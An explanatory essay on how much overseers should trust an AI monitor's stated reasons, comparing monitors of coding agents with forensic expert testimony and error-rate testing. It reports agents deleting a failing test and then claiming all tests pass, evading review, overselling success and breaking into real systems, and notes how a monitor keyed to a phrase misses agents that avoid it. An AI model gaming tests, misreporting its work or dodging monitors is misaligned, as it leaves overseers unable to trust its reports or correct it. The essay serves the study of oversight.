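# How much should overseers trust an AI monitor's stated reasons for its verdict?

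## What does an AI monitor report, and what is an overseer asked to believe?

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another AI system's outputs, actions or reasoning and judges whether something is wrong. Developers mostly use monitors on AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents write and run code, search the web and edit files. Each session produces a transcript of the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. The monitor reads the transcript and gives a verdict. A verdict that the session is suspect and needs attention is called a flag. The overseer is the person who receives the flag and decides what to do.

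A monitor built on a language model can also give a reason for its verdict, usually in a few sentences. The reason saves the overseer time by providing a place to start in a transcript that may run to hundreds of steps. It also makes the verdict more persuasive, but language models write fluent, specific prose whether or not they are right, so the quality of the writing is poor evidence for the verdict.

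### A deleted test

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its payment software to a newer version of a library and make sure the tests still pass. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should.) After the move, forty of the forty-one tests pass. The remaining test, which checks how refunds round to the nearest cent, fails three times, and at step 47 the agent deletes it. The agent then tells the user, "Migration complete, all tests pass", which is literally true because only the forty passing tests remain.

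That night a monitor reads the transcript. It returns a suspicion score of 86 out of 100, the verdict "suspect, needs human review", and this paragraph:

> The agent deleted the refund-rounding test at step 47, after the test failed three times. In its closing message, the agent reported that all tests pass and did not mention the deletion. The agent appears to have hidden a failure it could not fix.

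The overseer finds this report in a queue the next morning. Its first two sentences give reasons that anyone with access to the log can check by opening step 47 and the closing message. The last sentence interprets the agent's motive, which no line in the log can prove or disprove. Unless someone has compared the monitor's past scores with what turned out to be true, the score of 86 means only that the monitor ranks this session above one it scored at 60, not that there is an 86% chance it is right.

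The company and the numbers in this example are invented, but agents do behave like this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session from a public collection in which a user asked an agent to update some integration tests. The agent removed a failing test it hadn't managed to convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying agents, wrote an AI judge to find such sessions. For each transcript, the judge returns a yes-or-no flag and marks whether the case was a "tough call". If it finds the behaviour, it also marks whether it was severe. The "tough call" mark is useful because a confident written explanation can easily leave out that the verdict was close.

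### Three claims in one report

An overseer who accepts the monitor's report on the deleted test accepts three separate claims, perhaps without distinguishing them. The first is that the verdict is right, meaning that the agent did something that needs attention. The second is that the facts cited in the reason are true. The third is that the reason is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the verdict. All three could be true in the story so far, but small changes to it would make some false while leaving others true.

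Suppose the company had retired its old refund code a week earlier, and a notes file in the project tells anyone working there to delete the leftover tests. The agent read that file at step 12. Everything in the monitor's paragraph is still true. The test failed three times, the agent deleted it at step 47, and the closing message doesn't mention the deletion. But the verdict is wrong, because the agent did what the company wanted. An overseer who checks step 47 will find the deletion and become more confident in the wrong verdict. Checking the cited facts helps catch any that the monitor invented, but does very little to reveal facts it omitted, such as the instruction the agent read at step 12.

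A monitor can also reach the right verdict but cite false facts. Suppose the agent did hide a failure, but the monitor lost track of the steps in a long transcript and named the wrong step and the wrong test. The overseer opens step 47, finds a harmless edit to a comment, and dismisses a correct alarm.

Faithfulness is harder to see. Suppose the verdict is right and the facts are true, but the monitor reacted to something it never mentioned. The agent had written in its chain of thought that it would "work around" the failing test, and this monitor gives a high score to almost any session containing that phrase. The monitor then wrote about the deletion, which is a better justification. An overseer couldn't tell this from the monitor's paragraph. A tester could check by removing the phrase from the transcript, leaving the deletion in place, and running the monitor again. If the score fell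 from 86 to 15, the deletion alone was not enough to produce the verdict.

If the verdict was right, a wrong stated reason hardly matters for that session, but it matters a good deal for the next one. An overseer who has read fifty explanations citing deleted tests will conclude that the monitor catches deleted tests, and will worry less about them. If the monitor was actually reacting to a phrase that agents used when they deleted tests, it will pass a session in which an agent deletes a test without using that phrase.

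A monitor's verdict can also be wrong even when its stated reason is faithful. For example, a monitor may mistake a renamed file for a deleted one, flag the session because of that, and give the deletion as its reason. This reason accurately describes what led to the verdict, even though the monitor misread what happened.

Each claim has to be checked differently. To judge the verdict, the overseer has to know what the agent was supposed to do, which may mean asking the user or reading the whole project. The overseer can check the cited facts against the log alone. Testing whether the stated reasons are faithful takes experiments on the monitor, usually many of them, and can't be done by reading one report. An overseer with five minutes per flag can realistically check only the cited facts, and has to take the other two claims on trust.

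### Detection rate, false-positive rate and base rate

A single report also doesn't show how often the monitor is right. To measure that, someone has to run the monitor on many sessions for which the correct verdict is already known and count the results. The table shows invented counts for 10,000 sessions.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad sessions | 180 | 20 | 200 |
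| Harmless sessions | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| All sessions | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of truly bad sessions that the monitor flags, which is 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, which is 196 of 9,800, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are truly bad, which is 200 of 10,000 and also happens to be 2%.

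A false-positive rate of 2% means that the monitor flags 2% of harmless sessions, not that 2% of its flags are wrong. In the table, 196 of the 376 flags are wrong, slightly more than half, because harmless sessions far outnumber bad ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions were bad, the same monitor would raise about 200 false flags and 9 true ones, and each false flag could come with a well-written explanation.

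The overseer gets no paragraph about the 20 missed sessions. Overseers see a monitor's stated reasons only for the sessions it flagged, so someone who learns about a monitor by reading its reasons learns nothing about its misses.

The base rate is the rate an organisation is least likely to know of the three, because measuring it properly would mean establishing the truth about a large sample of ordinary sessions. Zhang gives a rough idea of its size and how much it varies. In the public collection, an AI judge marked 1.9% of sessions as severe evasion of monitoring or review and 1.8% as severe overselling of success. In Transluce's own coding traffic, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. These figures include any errors the judge made. Even so, a monitor that is tolerable in one of those settings could overwhelm its overseers with false flags in the other.

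### Who uses monitors, and on what scale

By the end of 2026, the leading developers routinely used AI monitors. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, noted in January that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already used them during training, evaluation and deployment. In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) described monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. It added that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models, so an overseer may be reading one model's account of what a closely related model did.

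Most of what outsiders know about this comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, they are the only companies known to have published anything about their offline monitoring, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents inside Google and Meta as well. An offline monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted, so in the story of the deleted test, the test was gone hours before anyone saw the flag. Human reviewers look at the flagged sessions, judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response.

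*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring at OpenAI. The first is activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states. They are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A probe outputs a number without a reason. The written explanation that reaches the human may therefore come from a model explaining a suspicion that another system raised first, in which case there is more than one answer to what produced the flag.

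Other monitors review an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can touch, and used to ask the user before each action outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies those requests instead. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Each denial comes with a rationale, which Codex reads first and uses to look for a safer route. It found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person heard about three of the 10,000 actions.

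The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests in 2026 after agents in one of them took action against real people. Before resuming, it introduced real-time monitoring of its test runs (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

People do not read the transcripts themselves mainly because there are too many. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The widest search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about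 4,000 years to read the full set and about 77 years to read the selected transcripts. The search found the four incidents already known and nothing else as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four, and Anthropic noticed the gap only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Routine monitoring filters out just as much. In March 2026 SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI's internal monitor had covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of which OpenAI staff had planted as tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

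Volume is only part of the problem, because people also review badly when requests keep coming. Trębacz and colleagues found that users who had to approve Codex's actions by hand sometimes approved commands they did not understand, because they were tired or lacked the expertise. Some turned the restrictions off altogether. A sizable minority had set a standing rule allowing every command that began with "python", which lets nearly anything through.

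### What the monitor has to work with

A stated reason can be no better than the evidence available to the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a property of the system being monitored, so even a very good monitor will do poorly with an agent that leaves little evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly serve as monitors, reading the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. In the deleted-test example, a monitor that reads the chain of thought might be able to quote the agent's plan to get rid of the test. The sentence "appears to have hidden a failure" would read the same without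 access to the chain of thought, but it would then be a guess about motive based on a deletion and a cheerful message.

The same primer says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Taylor and colleagues report that in AISI's own tests of new models, many of the properties that make agents monitorable are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

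### Why forensic science is a useful comparison

A juror who hears a fingerprint examiner testify is in much the same position as the overseer. The examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print, gives the opinion that the same finger made both, and points to the ridges that led to that opinion. The juror can see those ridges in enlarged photographs, which is roughly the check an overseer makes by opening step 47 and finding a deletion. But the juror cannot redo the comparison and does not know how often two different fingers would look that similar to an examiner. The juror still has to decide how much to believe someone who knows far more. The analogy is imperfect, because a tester can rerun a monitor on thousands of altered transcripts and nobody can do that with an examiner. However, forensic scientists have had decades to learn how far to trust an expert's reasons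 when the listener cannot repeat the work, while researchers in AI monitoring have had only a few years.

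## Why did forensic science come to demand testing rather than explanation?

In 1979 an Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape after a forensic analyst explained the blood-group evidence. A stain from the woman who accused Dotson contained type B substances. Dotson was type B, as are only 11% of white people. The analyst testified that the man who left the semen was also type B, which seemed to rule out 89% of men. But the analyst did not tell the jury that the woman was type B too. Her own fluids could have produced everything the test detected, so the result did not rule out any man. DNA testing excluded Dotson in 1988, and a year later he became the first convicted person in the United States to be cleared by DNA testing.

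Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, point out that the laboratory's methods were sound and the problem was the analyst's testimony. A juror who looked up Dotson's blood type and the 11% figure would have found both correct. The overseer in the story of the deleted test has the same problem when checking step 47. The deletion is there, but the monitor's paragraph doesn't mention the instruction that explains it.

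### DNA supplies the right answers

A forensic examiner who declares a match normally never finds out whether it was right, because nobody else knows who left the hair or the print. DNA analysis changed this. It was unreliable when it reached the courts in the late 1980s, and a New York court refused to admit it in a 1989 case, but scientists then developed tested procedures that made it accurate enough to check the other methods against. This history comes from *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). By 2016, DNA had exonerated 342 convicted people, 20 of whom had been sentenced to death. Roughly half of those 342 cases had relied in part on expert testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy.

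Microscopic hair comparison did poorly when checked against DNA. An examiner looks at hairs from the crime scene and the suspect under a microscope and judges whether their features match. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 170 hair comparisons from the bureau's own criminal cases. Examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of them, but DNA showed that in 9 of those 80, or 11%, the hairs came from different people. PCAST noted that the examiners may have done nothing wrong in those nine cases, because two people's hair can look alike.

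DNA refuted 11% of the declared matches, or nine of 80. This figure corresponds to the share of a monitor's flags that are wrong, not to its false-positive rate, and it depends on how many of the suspects really were the source. Even so, it is very hard to reconcile with an earlier study that suggested a false-positive rate of around 1 in 40,000. At that rate, examiners would make nine wrong matches in 80 only if about one in 5,000 of the hairs they compared truly came from the suspect. The 11% may also be too low, since the study used mitochondrial DNA, which maternal relatives and some strangers share, so it could not prove the other 71 matches right.

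One wrong hair match helped convict Santae Tribble of murder. An FBI analyst testified that a hair from a stocking mask "matched in all microscopic characteristics". Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison before DNA testing showed that none of the 13 hairs in evidence was his and one came from a dog.

After three such exonerations, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review what the bureau's hair examiners had told juries. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint announcement with both agencies and an association of defence lawyers, gave the early results. Reviewers had identified nearly 3,000 cases and worked through about 500. In 268 trials, prosecutors had used examiners' testimony to incriminate the defendant, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made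 such statements in testimony or in laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of those defendants had been executed by the time of the review.

These figures measure how often examiners exaggerated their evidence. A trial counted as erroneous if the examiner said the hair could have come from only one person, gave an unsupported probability for the match, or cited a record of past casework as proof of accuracy. Some of the 257 defendants were surely guilty, and the announcement did not estimate how many were not. The 11% and the 96% therefore measure different things. The method was wrong more often than its practitioners knew, and they nearly always told juries it was better than anyone had shown.

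The FBI's analysis of bullet lead failed in another way, because nobody had the data to say what a match meant. Its chemists measured the trace elements in a bullet from a crime scene and in the suspect's cartridges, and if the two agreed, experts linked them to the same batch or even the same box. But in 2004 a National Research Council committee found that a single uniform volume of molten lead could yield from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets, and that lead of the same composition might turn up at other times and places. The FBI gave up the practice in 2005 but still declared its firm support for the "scientific foundation" of the analysis, which was right in the narrow sense that the chemical measurements were good.

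### How experts overstated their evidence

Garrett and Neufeld reviewed the trials of people whom DNA evidence later exonerated to see how widespread such testimony was. They identified 156 trials with forensic testimony and obtained transcripts for 137. In 82 of these, or 60%, a prosecution analyst drew conclusions that misstated the data or had no data to support them. The table lists the kinds of faulty conclusions they found. A trial can appear in more than one row.

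| What the analyst did | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presented a result that excluded nobody as evidence against the defendant | 48 | Gary Dotson's blood type |
| Explained away evidence in the defendant's favour | 23 | Type A substances fitted neither Paul Kordonowy nor the victim, and the analyst suggested bacteria had made them |
| Got a real statistic wrong | 13 | In Perry Mitchell's trial, the analyst halved the correct 35% to 17.5% |
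| Gave a number with no data behind it | 5 | A 1 in 10,000 chance that two hairs came from someone other than Jimmy Ray Bromgard |
| Claimed rarity in words with no data behind it | 19 | The chance of another person having hair like Calvin Scott's was remote |
| Declared that the evidence came from the defendant | 6 | "That tooth caused that injury", of Ray Krone |

The second row deserves an overseer's attention. When a result in Kordonowy's case pointed to someone else, the analyst improvised a technical-sounding but unsupported reason to ignore it.

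The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, practices and hospitals in 25 states, and 61 of the 72 gave it in only one of the trials. The problem therefore extended beyond a few rogue analysts. Defence lawyers seldom cross-examined analysts about the invalid testimony and seldom had experts of their own, so the adversarial process mostly failed to stop it.

All 137 trials ended in the conviction of an innocent person, and most were rape cases from the 1980s, so the 60% figure cannot be generalized to all forensic testimony. Garrett and Neufeld acknowledge this. They also do not claim that the testimony caused the convictions, since eyewitnesses and other evidence supported most of them.

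Other reviews found the same habits in fields other than hair and blood analysis. PCAST collected examples of examiners testifying that they were "100 percent certain", that their error rate was "essentially zero", or that a bullet came from one gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world". A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in every 11 million cases, reasoning that the bureau knew of only one mistake. Many experts also stated conclusions "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a phrase with no agreed meaning in science.

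### The reports of 2009 and 2016

Congress had asked for a wider study in 2005. The committee that carried it out included forensic scientists, lawyers and researchers from other fields. Its report, the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), found that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect a sample to one specific person or source with high certainty. For many other methods, there was a "notable dearth" of published studies on whether they worked at all. The committee did not call these methods useless, but it wanted research to establish what conclusions each could support. A hair, for example, may reliably reveal something about the person it came from, even if it cannot identify that person.

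The 2009 report started a long discussion and led to a national commission, but it did not specify what standard a method had to meet before a court could rely on it. In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what more scientists could do, and PCAST set out to define that standard, dividing reliability into two questions.

A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner reaches the same result again on samples from the same sources. Reproducible means that different examiners reach the same result on the same samples. Accurate means that examiners get the right answer, both when two samples share a source and when they do not. The method does not have to meet these standards every time, but studies must have measured how often it does.

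*Validity as applied* means that the examiner has reliably applied the method in practice. Tests must have shown that the examiner can do this, and the procedures, results and laboratory notes must be open to other scientists so they can check whether the examiner did it in this case. The examiner also must not claim that a match is stronger than the evidence supports. If studies have found a false-positive rate of 1 in 50, the examiner may not imply a lower one.

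A method can have one kind of validity without the other. DNA analysis of a single person's blood is foundationally valid, but a technician who swaps two tubes will still produce a wrong result. A bite-mark examiner may follow the protocol perfectly, but that will not help if nobody has shown that the protocol works.

PCAST also distinguished objective methods, whose steps are specified fully enough to leave little or no room for judgement, from subjective ones, in which the examiner decides which features matter and how much agreement is enough. Researchers can validate an objective method one step at a time. They have to test a subjective method as a whole, using black-box studies in which many examiners work on problems with known answers and the researchers count the errors. PCAST applied this standard to seven methods, with the following results.

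| Method | PCAST's finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Foundationally valid. Human error in the laboratory is far likelier than a chance match |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when examiners interpret it subjectively. Some software is valid within limits, such as three contributors with the smallest supplying at least 20% of the DNA |
| Bite marks | Far from valid, with poor prospects. Examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite |
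| Fingerprints | Foundationally valid, with a false-positive rate probably higher than many jurors expect |
| Firearms | Short of the standard, with only one properly designed study |
| Footwear, linking a print to one particular shoe | Not valid, with no appropriate studies |
| Hair | No full evaluation, but the studies that the Justice Department cited did not establish validity |

Fingerprint examination shows that a field can meet this standard. Examiners claimed to be infallible for about a century without measuring their accuracy, which the FBI Laboratory tested after the 2009 report. The field could no longer claim to be infallible, but courts continued to admit fingerprint evidence.

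### PCAST's argument

PCAST's case for testing begins with the point that a juror needs to know how often examiners declare a match between samples from the same source, and how often they do so between samples from different sources. The value of a declared match depends on these two frequencies, and nobody can work them out by examining the two samples in the case more closely.

Experience doesn't show fingerprint examiners how often they are wrong, because casework does not come with answers. An examiner with 20 years in the job has seen thousands of prints but has no record of which matches were wrong, and so cannot learn from them. The figure of one error in 11 million came from counting only the mistakes that had come to light. When the FBI later tested fingerprint examiners on prints whose source was known, the error rate was roughly one in several hundred.

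PCAST considered training an even weaker basis, because it shows only that a person has learned a procedure, which may not work. A pseudoscience can also have certification, accreditation, professional societies, written protocols and codes of ethics, so these don't show that a method works. Agreement among practitioners doesn't show this either, since bite-mark examiners agree that their own method is valid.

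Many examiners also argued from theory that their method must work because every fingerprint, gun barrel or shoe sole is unique. One researcher took 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, all worn by one runner, and found small differences between their tread marks. PCAST did not doubt this finding, since any two objects differ if one looks closely enough. But the runner had made those marks carefully, with polish on paper. The uniqueness of shoes does not show whether an examiner can tell two apart from a partial print on a dirty floor, which is what a court needs to know.

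The firearms examiners' professional association had a written theory of identification, which PCAST found circular. The theory lets an examiner declare that two toolmarks have a common origin when they are in "sufficient agreement", and it defines sufficient agreement as so much agreement that it is a practical impossibility for a different tool to have made the mark. When PCAST raised this with the FBI Laboratory, the laboratory replied that practical impossibility is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

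PCAST concluded that only tests on known cases, not experience, training, professional practice or theory, can show how often a subjective method is right. That conclusion is hard to fault. But PCAST went too far when it wrote that, without an estimate of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar has "no probative value". A method can be useful even if its error rate is unknown, and DNA testing did not contradict most of the hair matches in the 2002 study. A more defensible claim is that a listener who doesn't know the error rate can't tell a strong match from a worthless one, and is likely to give it too much weight.

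PCAST also limited its standard to experts who compare features and tell a criminal court what the comparison proves. It accepted that a surgeon may judge another surgeon's conduct from experience, and that detectives may follow leads from exploratory methods.

### Objections and replies

The FBI responded on the day of publication with its *Comments on President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. It agreed that forensic science needed high standards and more research, but objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria, applied them inconsistently, and never said how many studies were enough. It also said PCAST had left out numerous published studies that seemed to meet the criteria.

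To check the last charge, PCAST asked the Justice Department and others to name the missing studies, as it described in an addendum to its report (PCAST, 2017). Twenty-six parties replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already read. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies. In the addendum, PCAST also specified that at least two properly designed studies were needed.

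The FBI also objected to what PCAST said about proficiency tests, which check individual examiners on samples with known answers. PCAST had called these tests the only way to show that an examiner can apply a method. The FBI responded by quoting the 2009 report, which recommended blind proficiency tests to measure a worker's accuracy, not to determine error rates. But PCAST had also separated the two, recommending proficiency tests for the examiner and separate studies for the method, so the two sides disagreed less than the FBI suggested.

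The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 district attorneys, was angrier. It complained that PCAST's working group included no forensic scientists and that its chair, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project. The complaint had some merit, because PCAST itself had insisted that people with no stake in the outcome should run validation studies. But it does not much affect PCAST's conclusions, because anyone can check whether the studies are missing.

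For firearms, the association did cite a list of more than 40 studies. PCAST answered that most firearms studies had flawed designs. It said the worst of them always included the right gun among the choices, which let examiners succeed by elimination, and understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold. For bite marks, the association praised the training of forensic dentists and argued that the method is useful in child abuse cases, where only a few people could have left the mark. Neither point provides an error rate, and PCAST reported that none of the 26 respondents had identified a study that established the method's validity.

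The association's best argument was legal. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, covers "technical" and "specialized" knowledge as well as science, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Supreme Court allowed such testimony if it has a reliable basis in the knowledge and experience of its field. On this view, firearms examiners do not have to be scientists. PCAST's addendum did not answer this argument. The argument may well be good law, but it affects only what a court may admit, and jurors still don't know how often the examiner is wrong.

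Fingerprint examiners' method had passed. Their subcommittee in the national body that writes forensic standards agreed that black-box studies were necessary, but feared that they would take scarce money from research into how examiners reach decisions, and so delay replacing judgement with objective measurement. PCAST largely agreed, writing that once tests have established a subjective method, more of the same tests are less valuable than work on an objective replacement. A field that has no such tests can run them, or its examiners can stop testifying until they have built an objective method. The subcommittee also compared examiners to doctors, who often treat patients on experience alone. PCAST replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, which is not true of an expert witness for the prosecution.

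In their reply, hair examiners acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate of microscopic hair comparison, but said this did not make the discipline "any less scientific". PCAST saw that as the central issue and, after a wider search of the literature, concluded that no studies established the method's validity.

One dispute in the addendum concerned software for interpreting DNA mixtures. In a New York murder case, two competing programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, had given conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because the program's mathematics made it impossible to implicate the wrong person. The mathematics was sound, but applying it required assumptions about how DNA profiles behave, and those could be wrong. So PCAST still wanted the program tested on samples with known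 contributors, even though a mathematical derivation is a very good explanation.

### What this means for a monitor's reason

PCAST called a method objective if its steps are specified well enough for a machine to carry them out. An AI monitor is a machine, but when it is built on a language model, nobody has specified the steps by which it decides that a session is suspect. For this argument, it is therefore like a fingerprint examiner, and people can offer the same substitutes for testing.

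The few sessions that staff plant as tests reveal more about a monitor's accuracy than the tens of millions of ordinary sessions a developer might cite as its experience, because the ordinary ones come without known answers. A developer might also say that the underlying model was trained on a vast amount of code, or that the monitoring team follows an approved procedure, but both may be true of a monitor that is wrong half the time. A well-written reason, like a theory, explains why the verdict could be right, but an overseer who finds it plausible still does not know how often verdicts with equally plausible reasons are wrong.

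Checkable reasons are better, but they have the bullet-lead problem. The overseer can confirm that the agent deleted a test at step 47 and did not mention it. How suspicious that is depends on how often agents do the same thing in harmless sessions, which the overseer cannot learn from one session's log. PCAST gave an example of a fact that is precise and true but worthless as evidence. An expert might impress a jury by testifying that a certain stretch of a certain gene is exactly 174 nucleotides long in two DNA samples, although more than 99.9% of people have the same length there. A monitor's report that an agent "wrote to a temporary directory at step 31 and opened a network connection at step 32" may be just as uninformative.

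In PCAST's scheme, a monitor's stated reason can help overseers check validity as applied. PCAST wanted laboratory notes open to review so that others could see whether the examiner had done the work properly. Similarly, if a monitor cites a deletion at step 47 and step 47 is a harmless edit, the overseer has caught a misapplication that an average error rate would not reveal. But this check is useful only if someone has already tested the monitor, because an accurate citation doesn't show that the monitor is reliable, just as a bite-mark examiner's tidy notes don't show that bite-mark analysis is valid.

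How much testing to demand depends on how the flag will be used. PCAST held courtroom evidence to a higher standard than investigative leads. A flag that only prompts someone to read a transcript is closer to a lead, while one that triggers a system shutdown, or is later cited as proof that a model is deceptive, is closer to courtroom evidence.

### What courts have changed

Courts have accepted parts of the argument, mostly those about wording. Some judges acted before PCAST did. In January 2016 a Massachusetts judge vacated George Perrot's conviction, partly because the FBI had acknowledged its errors in hair comparison. The same month, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court wrote that an examiner's claim of certainty about toolmarks had "the same probative value as the vision of a psychic". In February the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended a moratorium on bite-mark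 identification in criminal trials.

The Justice Department was less receptive. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said in September 2016 that it would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit, and in 2017 it let the national commission on forensic science lapse. Most courts still admit fingerprint and firearms testimony. Judges who have acted have more often limited what examiners may claim than excluded their testimony. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), for example, a divided Maryland Supreme Court held that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could say only that the marks on the bullets were consistent or inconsistent with that gun.

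An amendment to Rule 702 in December 2023 made the most general change. The side that offers an expert must now show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method. According to the official note to the amendment, forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, which leaves room for methods that have no estimate.

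Old convictions have proved harder to overturn. Charles McCrory went to prison in Alabama in 1985 for the murder of his wife, after a dentist matched his teeth to marks on her body. The dentist later withdrew the testimony, but the state courts let the conviction stand, and in July 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to urge legislatures to give people convicted on discredited science a way to challenge their convictions in court.

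In August 2025, federal rule-makers published a draft Rule 707, open for comment until February 2026. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability requirements as an expert's opinion under Rule 702.

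## How are error rates measured when the method is a person's judgement?

Fingerprint examiners have no written rule for deciding that two prints are similar enough, so researchers have no rule to check. Researchers can still measure how often examiners are right, as in the black-box studies that PCAST required for foundational validity. The examiners' explanations don't affect the score.

Testers can run the same kind of study on an AI monitor, and it can mislead them in the same ways.

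### Building a study

PCAST's model was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), a study by FBI scientists and the research organisation Noblis. The researchers recruited 169 practising examiners. Most volunteered, and employers encouraged or required the others to take part. Their median experience was ten years, and 83% were certified.

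The researchers then needed prints whose source they knew for certain. They combined 356 marks like those left at crime scenes with 484 reference prints from known people, some of poor quality, to make 744 pairs. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. To make the different-finger pairs realistic, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked like the marks. Police use such searches to find suspects, and these searches turn up the most confusing wrong candidates.

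The measured error rate depends heavily on which pairs of fingerprints the experts compare. PCAST describes an Australian study in which 37 experts made no false matches in 444 comparisons of randomly paired prints, but three in 444 comparisons of similar-looking prints. A researcher can therefore get a low error rate by choosing easy pairs.

Each examiner in the FBI study received about 100 pairs in a fixed order and could not go back to earlier ones. For each pair, the examiner could declare a match, exclude the finger as the source, call the comparison inconclusive, or reject the mark as too poor to use. PCAST also says that in a study of this kind, nobody who deals with the examiners should know the right answers, the researchers should fix their analysis in advance, and people with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the work. The FBI study did not meet the last condition.

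The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of different-source pairs, a false-positive rate of about 0.15%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of same-source pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of having made a wrong exclusion since their training.

The examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was. For exclusions, the ratings predicted accuracy fairly well, but examiners marked 13 of 450 wrong exclusions "Very Easy/Obvious". They rated only two of the six false matches as difficult. An overseer who relies on a judge's sense of difficulty would therefore catch some errors and miss others.

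About seven months later, 75 of the examiners looked at some of their pairs again. PCAST reports that they made no false matches in 476 conclusive comparisons, even though the retest included four pairs that the same examiners had falsely matched before. They repeated roughly 30% of their wrong exclusions.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an examiner judges 60 different-source pairs and makes no false matches. An examiner who is wrong 2% of the time would also get through 60 pairs without a mistake about 30% of the time, so an observed error rate of zero on this test is not enough to rule out a true rate of 2%.

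When a test finds no errors, statisticians calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher error rate would make a clean record less likely than that. For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%, and for 300 trials it is 1.0%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, so showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

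A small test can't rule out a high error rate. Even with no errors in ten trials, the upper bound on the true rate is 26%. When a study does find errors, the bound is the true rate at which that many errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Statisticians accept several formulas for this bound, which give values between 1.9% and 3.2% for no errors in 100 trials.

PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper bound because it considered underestimating the false-positive rate more dangerous than overestimating it. It also wanted the rate to cover only conclusive answers, since prosecutors rarely bring an inconclusive comparison to court. Dropping 455 inconclusive answers from the FBI study leaves six errors in 3,628 conclusive ones, or 0.17%. The upper bound is 0.33%, which PCAST expressed as a rate that could be as high as 1 in 306.

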